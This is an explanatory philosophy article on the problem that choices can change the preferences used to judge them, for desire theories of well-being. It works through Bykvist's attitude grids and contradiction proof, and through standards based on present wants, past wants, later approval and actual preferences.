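# Can a principle of maximising preference satisfaction be stable when acting on it changes the preferences?

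## What is the problem?

On desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. It is one of the leading accounts of well-being in philosophy and has many followers in economics. Under a maximising principle, people should choose the available option with the greatest total value. Anyone who accepts both should choose whatever gives people the most of what they want. This advice is clear enough when wants stay the same, but many choices change them. Someone who takes up a career or gets married may come to care about different things than they otherwise would have, and it is then unclear which wants should be used to compare the options.

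### Value that depends on wants

The simplest form of desire theory, which the philosopher Chris Heathwood sets out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, holds that it is good in itself for a person to have a desire fulfilled and bad to have it frustrated. Stronger desires count for more. A desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted happens, even if the person never finds out. Most versions count only desires for things for their own sake, so a woman who wants snow in the mountains only for a ski trip gains nothing if it falls after she cancels the trip.

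Subjectivism about well-being, of which desire theory is the standard example, holds that how good a person's life is depends on their attitudes to what they get. Objective theories deny this for at least some goods, so on these theories friendship might benefit someone who has no interest in friends. Here, "preference-relative good" means anything whose value for a person depends on what that person wants or prefers.

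A preference differs slightly from a want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, because they belong to some agent, and comparative, because they rank one item against another. A person can want tea without comparing it with anything, but preferring tea means ranking it above something else. In the cases at issue here, a thing is nearly always preferred for its own sake.

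Preference-based standards gained support in the early twentieth century, largely because pleasure was hard to measure. The economist Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists could not accurately measure amounts of pleasure and should limit themselves to how people rank things. As such doubts grew, utilitarian philosophers also looked for a foundation other than pleasure. Some supporters had a moral reason too, including the economist John Harsanyi, who held, in a passage Heathwood quotes, that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

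A principle of maximising preference satisfaction can apply to one person, as a principle of prudence, or add up satisfactions across everybody, as preference utilitarianism does. Either version requires a ranking of the options, and that ranking has to come from somebody's preferences.

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2007) points out that the problem affects not only desire theory but also theories on which a good life combines worthwhile pursuits with the person's endorsement of them. Suppose that being married and being unmarried are equally worthwhile, and that the person's preference is supposed to break the tie. If that preference depends on whether the person marries, the tie could be broken by the preference they would have if married or the one they would have if unmarried, and these may favour different options.

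### How the standard moves

In an invented example, a young person must choose between a life in music and a life in sport, and either life will shape the person's tastes. After years of music, the person would rate the life in music at 6 and the life in sport at 4. After years of sport, the person would rate the life in music at 3 and the life in sport at 9. An attitude grid, which Bykvist uses for such cases, sets out these ratings. Each row represents a possible self, meaning the person as they would be if they took a given option, and each column represents a life.

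| | Life in music | Life in sport |
|---|---|---|
| Self after choosing music | 6 | 4 |
| Self after choosing sport | 3 | 9 |

Each row shows one self's attitudes to all the lives, and each column shows all the selves' attitudes to one life. A positive number means that the self favours the life, considered on its own. A negative number would mean that the self disfavours it, and zero would mean indifference. A self prefers one life to another if its row has a higher number for the first. For example, the athlete favours the musical life, at 3, but prefers the sporting one, at 9.

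If both rows ranked the lives in the same order, the person could apply the maximising principle by choosing the life ranked first (although even then, as the next section explains, what a person prefers can conflict with what he or she favours). Here the rows disagree, so the person needs to know which row to use. A natural answer is the row of the self who will exist after the choice. Let *u*(*s*, *l*) be the number that self *s* gives to life *l*, and let *s* be the self that the choice produces. If the person chooses music, *s* is the musician, and music wins by 6 to 4. If the person chooses sport, *s* is the athlete, and sport wins by 9 to 3. Each life is therefore best if the person chooses it, because the choice produces the preferences used to evaluate it.

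The person wanted advice before choosing, and the principle gives none, though some readers will see nothing wrong with this because the person will be glad of whichever life they pick. Bykvist argues that the problem is worse than an unhelpful tie, because the person would have to know which option they are going to take before they could find out which is best. A rational person who already believes they will choose music has no reason to keep deliberating about it, and one who believes they will not choose music no longer treats it as a real possibility. On this argument, the person can use the standard only once they have nothing left to decide. The argument assumes that nobody can rationally deliberate about an action while already holding a belief about whether they will do it. Bykvist cites several other philosophers who accept that claim, but it is a substantial assumption about agency,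 and the case against a shifting standard would be weaker without it.

A person may also end up preferring the option they didn't take, whichever one they choose. Bykvist describes someone who, if married, would adopt exacting ideals of marriage, find the actual marriage wanting and prefer to be single. If single, the same person would have more relaxed standards and prefer to be married. The principle gives no answer in this case, whereas it gives too many for the musician and the athlete, who each have a choice that the resulting self approves of.

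Nothing so far puts the two rows on a common scale, so we cannot simply compare 9 with 6 and conclude that sport is the better choice. If we halve the athlete's ratings, to 1.5 for music and 4.5 for sport, the athlete still favours both lives and still prefers sport, so the order and the signs are unchanged. Yet the largest number in that row is now below the musician's 6. Anyone who wants to say that the athlete would love sport more than the musician would love music has to explain what makes the two strengths of feeling comparable, much as if the selves were two different people. Bykvist thinks that such comparisons make sense and eventually relies on them, but he does not need them to state the problem.

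In this grid, Bykvist assumes that all the lives last equally long and that each possible self keeps the same attitudes, at the same strength, throughout its life. He also assumes that every self has some attitude to every life, and that these attitudes concern whole lives rather than single episodes. Finally, he assumes that any wants a desire theorist would exclude, such as irrational or inauthentic ones, have already been filtered out. These assumptions make the case less realistic, but they ensure that the disagreement between the rows cannot be explained by a passing mood or a muddled preference.

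### Three kinds of change

Some apparent changes in preference are harmless, because only a belief has changed. A person who buys fluoride toothpaste to prevent cavities, and then stops believing that fluoride prevents them, will probably lose the preference for fluoride but still want healthy teeth, and the options can still be judged by that wish. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much of what looks like changing taste, including addiction and fashion, is of this harmless sort, because people's underlying preferences stay the same while their information changes, in particular the prices and incomes they face. If that were true of every case, the musician and the athlete would not really disagree about what is worth having for its own sake, and the problem would largely disappear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four reasons to doubt that it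 is true of every case. Researchers have successfully explained much behaviour by real changes in preference. Shifts in behaviour accompany bodily changes, such as those in hormone levels and ageing. People notice that they no longer enjoy what they enjoyed as children and now enjoy other things. And it is hard to make sense of someone refining a taste, or training himself out of an appetite, if no preference ever changes. These reasons are not a proof, but together they make it hard to defend the view that underlying preferences never change.

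Where wants for things in themselves do change, three situations are easy to confuse.

In the first, wants change over time within a single life. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but becomes strongly averse to it as the day approaches. He becomes averse whatever he decides about the jump. He has to work out how much his past, present and future wants should each count. The philosopher R. M. Hare counted only wants about what is happening at the time one has them, so on his view the aversion outweighs the earlier wish. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* examines the related question of how far desire theories misjudge the weight of fleeting, long-standing and fluctuating desires.

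In the second, wants differ between options, as with music and sport, where only one of the two selves will ever exist. Remedies designed for change over time may not help here. Hare's rule, for example, does not resolve the disagreement, because at forty the musician prefers to be playing music and the athlete prefers to be competing, and both wants are about the present. Bykvist deals only with differences between options, and sets aside conflicts over time and the creation of new wants as separate problems.

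In the third case, an agent changes preferences in order to increase preference satisfaction. Derek Parfit, whose example Heathwood retells, imagines offering to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which will always be available. If we judge a life by adding up fulfilled desires and subtracting frustrated ones, the injection makes this person's life better, but Parfit expects few people to accept the offer. The supposed benefit comes entirely from the new desire, whereas the young person who chooses sport gets new tastes as a by-product of a career.

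The same grid can describe both. Suppose for now that the ratings share a scale, and that a careers adviser steers the young person into sport because the training would produce a self who gives ratings of nine. The numbers are the same, but the adviser is now using the person's future tastes as a means of raising the total. A principle that maximises satisfaction wherever it occurs has no obvious ground for objecting, so a difference between options can become a reason to change what people want.

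### Four tests

Proposals for repairing the principle differ in which of these problems they solve and what they give up to do so. Four tests make them easier to compare. The list of tests is this reference's own, though most of the tests have defenders in the literature.

A standard must first be coherent. It must not imply that one life is both better and not better than another for the same person, and it should not rank lives in a circle that leaves no best option. Bykvist derives a contradiction from two principles that supporters of desire theory find natural, so the theory's coherence is less certain than it seems.

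The second requirement is independence of the choice made, which means that the ranking of the options must be the same whichever option the person takes. The rule "Use the preferences of whoever you become" fails this requirement because it ranks music first if the person chooses music and sport first if they choose sport.

Third, what is good for people must depend on what they themselves care about, including what they care about after a change of character. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve sets a similar requirement for a public standard for questions of justice. As far as is reasonable, each person should be able to find in the standard the things she wants for herself, with roughly the importance she gives them.

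The last is that a standard should not count an option as better just because it leaves people with wants that are easier to satisfy. This permits changes of taste, even deliberate ones, as long as the case for them rests on something besides the new satisfactions they create.

A theory can easily pass some of these tests by failing another. A fixed list of objective goods can pass the second, because nobody's choice alters the list, but it fails the third. Letting the resulting self decide respects that self's attitudes but fails the second. It is hard to keep the ranking fixed while letting it depend on attitudes that change.

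The fourth test is disputed in a way that the others are not. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, divides desire theorists into a "proactive" camp, who think that acquiring a new satisfied desire is itself a benefit, and a "reactive" camp, who think that only satisfying existing desires can be one. The political theorist Brian Barry summarised the reactive view as "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". Some preference utilitarians accept the proactive view, and ordinary cases support it. Introducing a friend to a hobby she comes to love seems to benefit her, even if she had no desire for it beforehand. The drug case supports the reactive view. Dietz finds both views seriously attractive, but argues that every way he examines of turning the reactive view into a general theory of well-being has significant drawbacks.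 So failing only the fourth test does not refute a proposal, because someone who thinks that producing satisfied desires is good will regard the extra credit as deserved.

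## Does a preference-based standard contradict itself?

Bykvist's case against the coherence of a preference-based standard starts from two choices between lives. In the career choice, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Whichever life the philosopher chose, they would then prefer it to the other, as in the choice between music and sport. In the marriage choice, the person would prefer the life they didn't choose, since they would rather be single if married and married if single.

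Bykvist gives possible ratings for each case. On one way of matching them to the lives, the philosopher in Oxford rates Oxford at 0 and Sweden at −2, while the fiddler rates Oxford at 6 and Sweden at 8. The married self rates marriage at −2 and single life at 0, while the single self rates marriage at 8 and single life at 6. The selves disagree in both cases, whereas Bykvist's more surprising contradiction arises when they agree.

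### Two principles

Desire theorists usually hold that something is good for a person if and only if the person wants it, and that one thing is better for a person than another if and only if the person prefers it. Bykvist first corrects the link between wanting and goodness. Suppose wanting something just means preferring it to its absence. Nearly everyone prefers having no headache to having one, so nearly everyone would want not to have a headache, and the absence of one would be a positive good in their lives. People could even improve their lives by creating and satisfying more such wants, which the fourth test is meant to rule out. In fact, most of us dislike having a headache and are neutral about not having one.

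Bykvist therefore ties goodness to favouring rather than to preference. Roughly, people who favour something tend to be motivated to bring it about, to be glad when they think it has happened, and to see it in a good light. He then states two principles for whole lives:

- **World-Bound Well-Being.** A life is good for a person if and only if the person would favour it while leading it.
- **Dominance.** If a person would prefer life A to life B whichever of the two they led, then A is better for them than B.

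In the attitude grid's notation, *a* is the self who leads life *A* and *b* is the self who leads life *B*. Under World-Bound Well-Being, *A* is good for the person exactly when *u*(*a*, *A*) > 0. Under Dominance, *A* is better than *B* if *u*(*a*, *A*) > *u*(*a*, *B*) and *u*(*b*, *A*) > *u*(*b*, *B*).

Both principles are modest. If well-being depends on attitudes, it would be odd to call a life good for someone who would feel nothing for it while living it. Dominance applies only when the order of preference stays the same, and anyone who thinks preferences matter at all should presumably let them count in those cases. It does not apply to the career or marriage choice, because the selves there disagree.

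Theories that combine worthwhile pursuits with the person's endorsement are compatible with World-Bound Well-Being if it is limited to worthwhile lives, and with Dominance if it is limited to equally worthwhile lives. Some supporters of these theories would still object that an achievement can have a little value for a person who does not endorse it. Bykvist suggests that they read "good" as "significantly good".

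### The contradiction

For the proof, Bykvist takes the Oxford philosopher's ratings, 0 and −2, and puts the single person's ratings, 8 and 6, beneath them. He gives no story for the resulting grid, so suppose that Ana can stay in her home town or emigrate. If she stays, she will feel indifferent about her life there and dislike the idea of living abroad. If she emigrates, she will become a warmer person and love her life abroad, but think that she would have loved a life at home even more.

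| | Life at home | Life abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Ana if she stays | 0 | −2 |
| Ana if she emigrates | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction follows in six steps.

1. If Ana stays, she does not favour her life at home, which she rates at 0. By World-Bound Well-Being, that life is not good for her.
2. If Ana emigrates, she favours her life abroad, which she rates at 6. By World-Bound Well-Being, that life is good for her.
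3. Nobody is better off with a life that is not good for them than with one that is. So Ana is not better off at home than abroad.
4. Life at home is therefore not better for her than life abroad.
5. Both selves prefer life at home, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6. By Dominance, life at home is better for her than life abroad.
6. Life at home is both better and not better for Ana than life abroad.

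The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. If the top row is (*p*, *q*) and the bottom row is (*r*, *s*), the principles conflict whenever *r* > *s* > 0 ≥ *p* > *q*. This condition requires Ana's attitudes to differ between the two lives. If the rows were identical, *p* would equal *r*, which is impossible when *r* is above zero and *p* is not.

Yet Ana's order of preference never changes. Both selves put home first, and the only difference that matters is that one feels warmly about her own life and the other does not. A defender of the preference-based standard therefore cannot avoid the problem by limiting the standard to people whose rankings stay the same, because a change in what they feel warmly about can cause it.

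Bykvist (2010), in *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, the later published version of the argument, reverses the link between preference and betterness. The contradiction now threatens anyone who thinks a person's good depends on what they desire and who also accepts, in his words, that "you must prefer what is better for you". On a natural reading, one life cannot be better for Ana than another unless at least one of the two selves prefers it. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, states a principle of this kind for periods within a single life and calls it Comparative Endorsement.

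Ana's case conflicts with this version too. Life abroad is good for her and life at home is not, so life abroad is better, but neither self prefers it. This derivation assumes that a good life is always better than one that is not good, which is slightly stronger than step 3. But it covers more cases, because the conflict arises even if both selves are indifferent between the lives.

### What the proof assumes

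The derivation relies on only some of the idealisations behind the attitude grid.

| Assumption | Role in the derivation |
|---|---|
| Each self keeps the same attitudes throughout its life | Needed, so that there is a single answer to whether Ana favours the life she leads |
| The attitudes concern whole lives | Needed, because both principles are about whole lives |
| Every self has an attitude to every life | Needed only for the four ratings in Ana's grid |
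| All lives last equally long | Not needed; it removes a separate question about how length affects value |
| Irrational or inauthentic wants have already been removed | Not needed for the logic; it blocks the reply that defective wants cause the conflict |
| Each self's ranking is transitive, so that a self who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | Not needed with two lives |

The proof requires a meaningful zero in each row, but not a common scale for the two selves. If we divide the emigrant's ratings by ten, to 0.8 and 0.6, every step still holds. If we instead subtract 7 from both ratings, they become 1 and −1. She still prefers home, but she now disfavours her life abroad, so step 2 fails and the contradiction disappears.

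An economist who treats preferences purely as rankings will say that the choice of zero is arbitrary, so step 2 has no content. Bykvist answers that preferences themselves can supply a zero. On a definition he takes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a person is indifferent towards something if it is all the same to them whether it happens or not, and they favour anything they prefer to something they are indifferent towards. If that works, the economist can say that Ana loves her life abroad using only preferences. But the definition requires preferences about whether a thing happens at all, which a ranking of the two available lives does not include.

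### A circle of three lives

Someone might keep Dominance but only compare lives, without calling any of them good or bad. This removes Ana's contradiction, but Dominance causes a problem by itself once there are three options. Suppose a person can live in a city, on the coast or in the mountains. Bykvist uses the ratings below for three periods of one life, and they follow the same pattern as the three rankings in his earlier paper.

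| | City | Coast | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self in the city | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Self on the coast | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Self in the mountains | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each self ranks the three lives consistently. The city self puts the mountains first, then the city, then the coast. The coast self ranks them city, coast, mountains, and the mountain self ranks them coast, mountains, city. We can apply Dominance to each pair by asking the two selves whose lives are being compared.

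- **City and coast.** The city self prefers the city, by 2 to 1, and so does the coast self, by 3 to 2. The city is better than the coast.
- **Coast and mountains.** The coast self prefers the coast, by 2 to 1, and so does the mountain self, by 3 to 2. The coast is better than the mountains.
- **Mountains and city.** The mountain self prefers the mountains, by 2 to 1, and so does the city self, by 3 to 2. The mountains are better than the city.

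Whichever life the person picks, another one is better, so no option maximises value. Bykvist accepts that philosophers dispute whether "better than" could be circular, but he objects that a theory with this result is hard to use as a guide to action.

The circle resembles one that can arise in majority voting. In each comparison, two selves outvote a third. In the first, the mountain self, whom Dominance leaves out, would have preferred the coast to the city. A defender could therefore strengthen the condition by requiring every available self to agree. Unanimous preferences cannot form a circle if each self's ranking is transitive. But the stricter condition would rank the city above the coast when those were the only options, and would stop doing so once a mountain life became available. Bykvist argues elsewhere in the paper that attitudes a person would have only in some third life should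 not affect how two lives compare. The stricter condition also leaves the result in Ana's case unchanged, because she has only two possible selves and both prefer home.

### Ways out

One response is that a life is good, or better than another, only relative to a self. Neither life is good relative to the Ana who stays, and both are good relative to the Ana who emigrates, but home is better relative to both selves. These statements are consistent because nobody now claims that life abroad is good for Ana without qualification.

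Bykvist regards this relativism as a last resort because it tells us only what is good relative to one attitude or another, when we wanted to know what is good for the person. It gives little help with the career choice, since the person knew before asking for advice that Oxford is better relative to the philosopher and Sweden is better relative to the fiddler. In his 2022 paper, he similarly argues that if betterness is relative to periods of life, there is no stable answer to whether someone's life is improving. A relativist could reply that there is no further fact to find, and Bykvist's brief treatment does not refute that. But a maximising principle needs a single ranking of the options, so a relativist has to add a way of choosing among the selves or give up maximising.

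A second response is to reject World-Bound Well-Being and rely entirely on comparisons, as many economists would. Bykvist tests this idea with another grid, in which one career would make a man so bitter that he would hate both, while the other would make him so content that he would love both.

| | Life in job 1 | Life in job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self after job 1 | −20 | −20 |
| Self after job 2 | 20 | 20 |

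Neither self prefers one life to the other. Dominance as stated does not apply, because it covers only cases where both selves have a preference. But someone who goes purely by comparisons should presumably treat shared indifference the same way and call the lives equally good. Bykvist finds this absurd, since the man would hate one life and love the other.

Those who rely on comparisons may reply that Ana will regret not having stayed if she emigrates, and that preventing this regret matters more than giving her a life she favours. Bykvist answers that her rating of 6 is for the whole life abroad, including any regret, so subtracting for regret would count it twice. The example of the two jobs raises the same problem without regret, because neither self wishes for the other life.

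The example is persuasive, but it relies on a judgement that the fourth test makes controversial. The second job is better for the man only because it gives him attitudes that his life satisfies. Someone who takes the reactive view of desire satisfaction could deny that this makes the second life better. They would then need another explanation of what is wrong with a life its owner detests, perhaps that the bitterness is itself unpleasant. But the circle of three lives counts against keeping Dominance whatever one thinks about the two jobs.

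Another response denies that being better off is the same as having a better life, which blocks the proof's inference from step 3 to step 4. Bykvist regards that inference as uncontroversial, except in cases about creating people. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, gives a reason to doubt it. Replying to his work on change over time, she imagines a person who owns a watch and a ring all her life. When young, the person rates the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When old, she rates the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. To find how well the two objects together suit her while she is young, we add her ratings of both at that time, which gives 10 − 5 = 5. To find how good the ring is for her over her whole life, we add her young and old ratings of it, which gives −5 + 7 = 2. Moreno thinks the same distinction applies to periods of life. How well off someone is during a period depends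 on all the attitudes she has then, while how good the period is for her depends on all the attitudes she ever has towards it.

If this is right, "not better off" need not imply "not better for". But Moreno's distinction is harder to apply to Ana. Both periods of a life happen, so a young woman can dislike an old age she will actually have, whereas only one of Ana's two lives will happen. Moreno herself says that a self's attitude to something she merely would like or dislike if she had it does not affect how well her attitudes are satisfied. Where the selves disagree only in that way, Moreno accepts that we should consider only each self's attitude to her own period. The emigrant's rating of 8 for a life at home that she never leads seems to be an attitude of this kind.

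Bykvist himself avoids the contradiction by rejecting Dominance. He then has to accept that life abroad is better for Ana even though she would prefer home whichever life she led, so an adviser who tells her to emigrate cannot cite either self's ranking in support. This would be easier to accept if the emigrant would stop rating home so highly once she knew how flat she would feel there. Bykvist agrees that she would if she likes the idea of home only on condition that she would still like it once there. But other attitudes carry no such condition. Someone can want to be honest in later life even if he will have stopped caring about honesty by then, and Ana's attachment to home could rest on a similar ideal.

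This response requires the adviser to give up less than the others considered here. The adviser can still appeal to Ana's own attitudes, since she would love her life abroad and feel nothing for her life at home. The adviser does give up the claim that her rankings are decisive, but the circle of three lives is a reason to doubt that claim anyway.

Without Dominance, World-Bound Well-Being can still rank some lives by sign alone, that is, by whether the person leading each life favours it, disfavours it or is neutral about it. On the ratings above, fiddling is better than Oxford because the fiddler favours his life and the philosopher is neutral about his. Single life is also better than marriage, even though the single self would rather be married. But the musician and the athlete would each favour the life they led, so both lives are good and their signs can't be used to rank them. Bykvist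 ranks such lives by how strongly each self would favour its own, which requires a common scale that his proof did not need.

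## Can one set of preferences be picked as the standard?

A desire theorist can avoid both Ana's contradiction and the circle of three lives by letting a single self judge every option. One consistent set of attitudes cannot make a life both better and not better than another, or rank three lives in a circle. The hard part is choosing that self. It could be the person's present, past or future self, or whichever possible self turns out to be the real one.

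Bricker (1980) holds in *Prudence* that whether someone led a prudent life is an objective matter, provided that the person's concept of the good is definite enough. But he adds that people's values change over time, so their concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with their concept at another.

### Present wants

The attitude grid for music and sport has no row for the young person making the choice. Suppose we add one, in which the person rates music at 7 and sport at 2 before choosing. If present wants set the standard, music is better whichever the person goes on to choose. Reshaping tastes also gains nothing by this standard. A careers adviser can't make sport the better option by pointing out how much the young person would love it as an athlete, unless the young person already cares about that.

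This standard is weak on responsiveness. The athlete would rate the sporting life at 9, but the standard gives that rating no weight and uses the tastes of someone who has never trained.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a related objection to Humeanism, the view that people have a reason to do something only if it serves one of their current desires. He imagined someone who now wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will have lost the desire by then. On the Humean view, this person has a reason to buy one. Nagel thought buying it would be clearly irrational. A Humean can't reply by ignoring all current desires about the future, because those desires explain why people save for old age. *A defense of Humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that the view, correctly understood, can account for both prudence and other conduct motivated by present desires about the future.

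Derek Parfit complained that subjectivists cannot explain why the reasons we will have later should carry authority now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit is only partly right about people's intuitions, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority. Someone who takes present wants as the standard can answer that most people now want their later wants satisfied, so later wants count through a present one. That works for people who care about their future, but on this view a young man who feels nothing for his seventy-year-old self would have no reason to provide for him.

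However, Humeanism is a view about reasons, while desire theory is about what is good for people. Someone could think that the young man is rational to spend everything and that he makes his life worse by doing so. The persimmon example is therefore a weaker objection to using present wants to decide what it is rational to do today than to using them to measure how good a whole life is.

Present wants also keep changing. At eighteen, the person prefers music. If they take up sport anyway, at thirty they prefer sport, and the verdict on the original choice reverses. Keeping the first verdict requires still using the eighteen-year-old's preferences, which are by then past wants.

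### Past wants

Richard Brandt defended a desire theory in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). According to Heathwood's *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), by 1982 Brandt had decided that no version of the theory could deal satisfactorily with unstable desires, and he abandoned it. When desires change, the instruction "maximise desire satisfaction" is incomplete because it leaves open whether a desire counts before the person acquires it or after they lose it.

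Heathwood illustrates the difficulty with a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. Suppose he held the old preference for thirty years and will hold the new one for another twenty, always with the same strength. If his friends go by how many years he wants each kind of music for that party, they should play rock, even though he no longer wants to hear it. Going only by what someone wants at the moment doesn't work either. In Heathwood's other example, a person's preference for pushpin, a children's game, will last one more day, and then he will prefer poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin permanently because he wants it now would not be good for him.

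Heathwood replies to Brandt that a fulfilled want benefits people only if they want the thing and get it at the same time. This gives the right answer in both examples. The man at the party wants easy listening while the music is playing. The other person will spend decades wanting poetry and getting it, and those decades far outweigh one day without pushpin.

The requirement rules out any benefit from fulfilling a want that the person has given up. Heathwood admits that its implications for wants about another time are less clear. Someone may now want to have had a happy childhood. If she did have one, we could say that she gets what she wants now, because it is now true that her childhood was happy, or that she doesn't, because her childhood is over.

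Heathwood leaves the question open because he prefers a different theory, on which welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. On that theory, it is good for the man to expect rock at his party for thirty years, and then to expect easy listening once his tastes have changed. His friends would do best to promise him rock for most of his life and then quietly switch to easy listening. For anyone who objects that his earlier expectation was false, Heathwood describes how to add a requirement that the belief be true.

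Some past wants seem to matter more than a taste in party music. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses someone who always wanted to be a poet and then changed his mind. His wish may have been an ideal, so that he wanted to write poems even if he later stopped caring about poetry. It still seems odd to tell him that he should now write poems for his own good. But anyone who counts future wants on the grounds that timing makes no difference will find it hard to explain why this past want should count for nothing.

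Cardiff University's post *Choosing for changing selves I* offers a reason to give past wants some weight. It treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group, with the current self deciding for the others. If earlier selves made sacrifices to put the current self in its position, the current self may owe their values some consideration. For example, the poet's younger self might have worked nights for years to pay for his studies.

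That may be a good reason to honour an old ambition, but it resembles the reason for repaying a debt, which need not benefit the person who repays it. Heathwood argues similarly that if we have an obligation to carry out the wishes of the dead, it does not come from any effect on their welfare. He also notes that past wants are often good evidence of what a person wants now or will want later, which partly explains why we consider them.

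A desire theorist who wants past desires to count for more than this can adopt a rival to Heathwood's view, on which a fulfilled desire is good for the person at the time they have the desire. If the band plays rock, the man was better off in his thirties than he would otherwise have been, although nobody could have known it until he was fifty. The party doesn't have to change the past for this to be true, just as an event in 2010 can make a prediction from 1990 correct without altering anything that happened in 1990.

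The rival view explains how fulfilling an abandoned want could benefit somebody, but unlike Heathwood's requirement, it doesn't settle what the friends should play. They still have to choose between benefiting the man in his thirties and benefiting him at fifty. If every year counts equally, they are again weighing thirty years against twenty.

This rule settles less when the choice itself shapes the wants because, as with Hare's rule, the musician and the athlete both get what they want while they want it. Heathwood can still rank the two lives by comparing the total satisfaction in each. But he then has to count both selves' wants and measure their strength on a common scale, so he is no longer picking one set of preferences. The totals also count the satisfaction of new wants in full, as in Parfit's case of the addictive drug. Heathwood says the case doesn't persuade him to stop adding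 up satisfactions.

### Later approval

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go out to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and concluded that she should work. Someone choosing between a highly paid job with eighty-hour weeks and a job that leaves time for the family might reason the same way. Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, rather than feeling happy.

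The same reasoning seems much less convincing in other cases. A fourteen-year-old is considering having a baby now. Having one would make it harder for her to get a good education, and she would be better prepared to be a mother when she was older. But if she has the child, she will love him and won't wish that she had waited. Harman thinks the girl would be reasoning badly if she concluded from this that she should conceive now.

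Harman considers only cases in which the later gladness is reasonable and doesn't rest on misleading evidence. This excludes a case in which a drug distorts someone's judgement so badly that she makes terrible choices and is glad of them all. It also excludes a case in which an explorer comes across misleading evidence that a costly expedition produced an important discovery. The girl's case meets the restriction, because a mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists.

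Harman points out that in some of these cases the person can expect to be glad whichever way she chooses. In another of her examples, parents must decide whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse it, deafness will shape his interests and friendships, and they will love the person he becomes and be glad of their decision. They can expect to be glad if they accept it too, since they will love the child who grows up hearing. Applying the same inference to each choice leads to the conclusions that they should refuse the implant and that they should not. These can't both be true, so the inference fails at least once.

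The choice between music and sport has the same structure, because the person will be glad to have chosen whichever one they choose. In the marriage case, neither choice will leave the person glad, so the reasoning supports neither.

Harman formulates a principle that might lie behind the inference, which she calls Reflection for Desires. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she won't then be in a worse position to judge, either in her evidence or in her values. According to the principle, she should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs, on the ground that a future self with evidence at least as good as ours is in effect an expert, and we should believe what experts reasonably believe.

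A desire theorist has difficulty borrowing this defence. My future self can be an expert on next week's weather because there is a fact about the weather that we are both trying to get right. On desire theory, which life is better for the young person depends on what people want, so there is no independent fact for the athlete to discover through experience. The athlete wants different things, but that does not make the athlete's wants better evidence. Deference does make sense when the young person dislikes sport only because they don't know what training is like. In that case the athlete corrects a mistaken belief, and the underlying preference may never have changed.

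Harman also notes in passing that the principle applies only if the person has already decided, because otherwise she can't predict which preference she will have. The principle can therefore confirm a decision but can't help someone make one. Once the young person has settled on music, the musician's preference is predictable and the principle supports music, but it would have supported sport if she had settled on that instead.

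The reasoning about the paper perhaps seems so good because Harman would also have regretted going to the film. Whichever she chose, her later self would have preferred the evening of work, so asking whether she would be glad she had worked was a shortcut to the same answer.

But agreement between the later selves isn't always enough. Both of Ana's possible selves prefer life at home, so by the "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning she should stay there. Because later approval is a comparison between lives, it is open to the same objection as Dominance: it can favour a life the person cares nothing for over one she would love.

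### The actual world

If the young person chooses music, the athlete will never exist, and it may seem strange to let the athlete's tastes count at all. This suggests using only the preferences of the self who actually exists, a view Bykvist calls actualism. On this view, a life is good for a person if they actually favour it, and better than another if they actually prefer it. The view has two forms, because we can read "actual" in two ways.

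On the shifting reading, "actual" works like "here", which refers to wherever the speaker is. This reading gives the same result as using the preferences the person ends up with, so Oxford is better only if the philosopher moves there.

Bykvist points out an odd consequence of actualism. The married person in the marriage case prefers single life, so single life is better for them. If they were single, they would prefer marriage, and single life would no longer be better. A life can then be better for someone even though it would not be better if they led it, which Bykvist thinks is impossible. An actualist might accept this as a result of letting value follow preference, but people don't normally use "better" this way. Someone told that single life would be better for them expects it to still be better once they are single.

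The shifting reading also affects which actions are right. If the right choice is the one with the best outcome for the person, then moving to Oxford is right if the philosopher moves there and wrong if they don't. Bykvist's argument about deliberation applies here, because the philosopher would have to predict the choice before finding out which option is right. Bykvist allows that people who have predicted their own choice can give up the prediction and start deliberating again, but they then lose their answer about which option is right, because it depended on the prediction.

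Bykvist's complaint is about guidance. In *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007), he argues that it is not inherently paradoxical for whether an action is right or wrong to depend on whether someone performs it.

Herlitz (2019), in *Stable and Unstable Choices*, proposes a condition on rational choice that bears on the same problem. An option is maximal if no other option is better. Herlitz holds that it is irrational to accept a decision method or normative theory if, under it, choosing a maximal option sometimes makes that option non-maximal. He uses the condition to reject some theories of distribution that give weight to the status quo.

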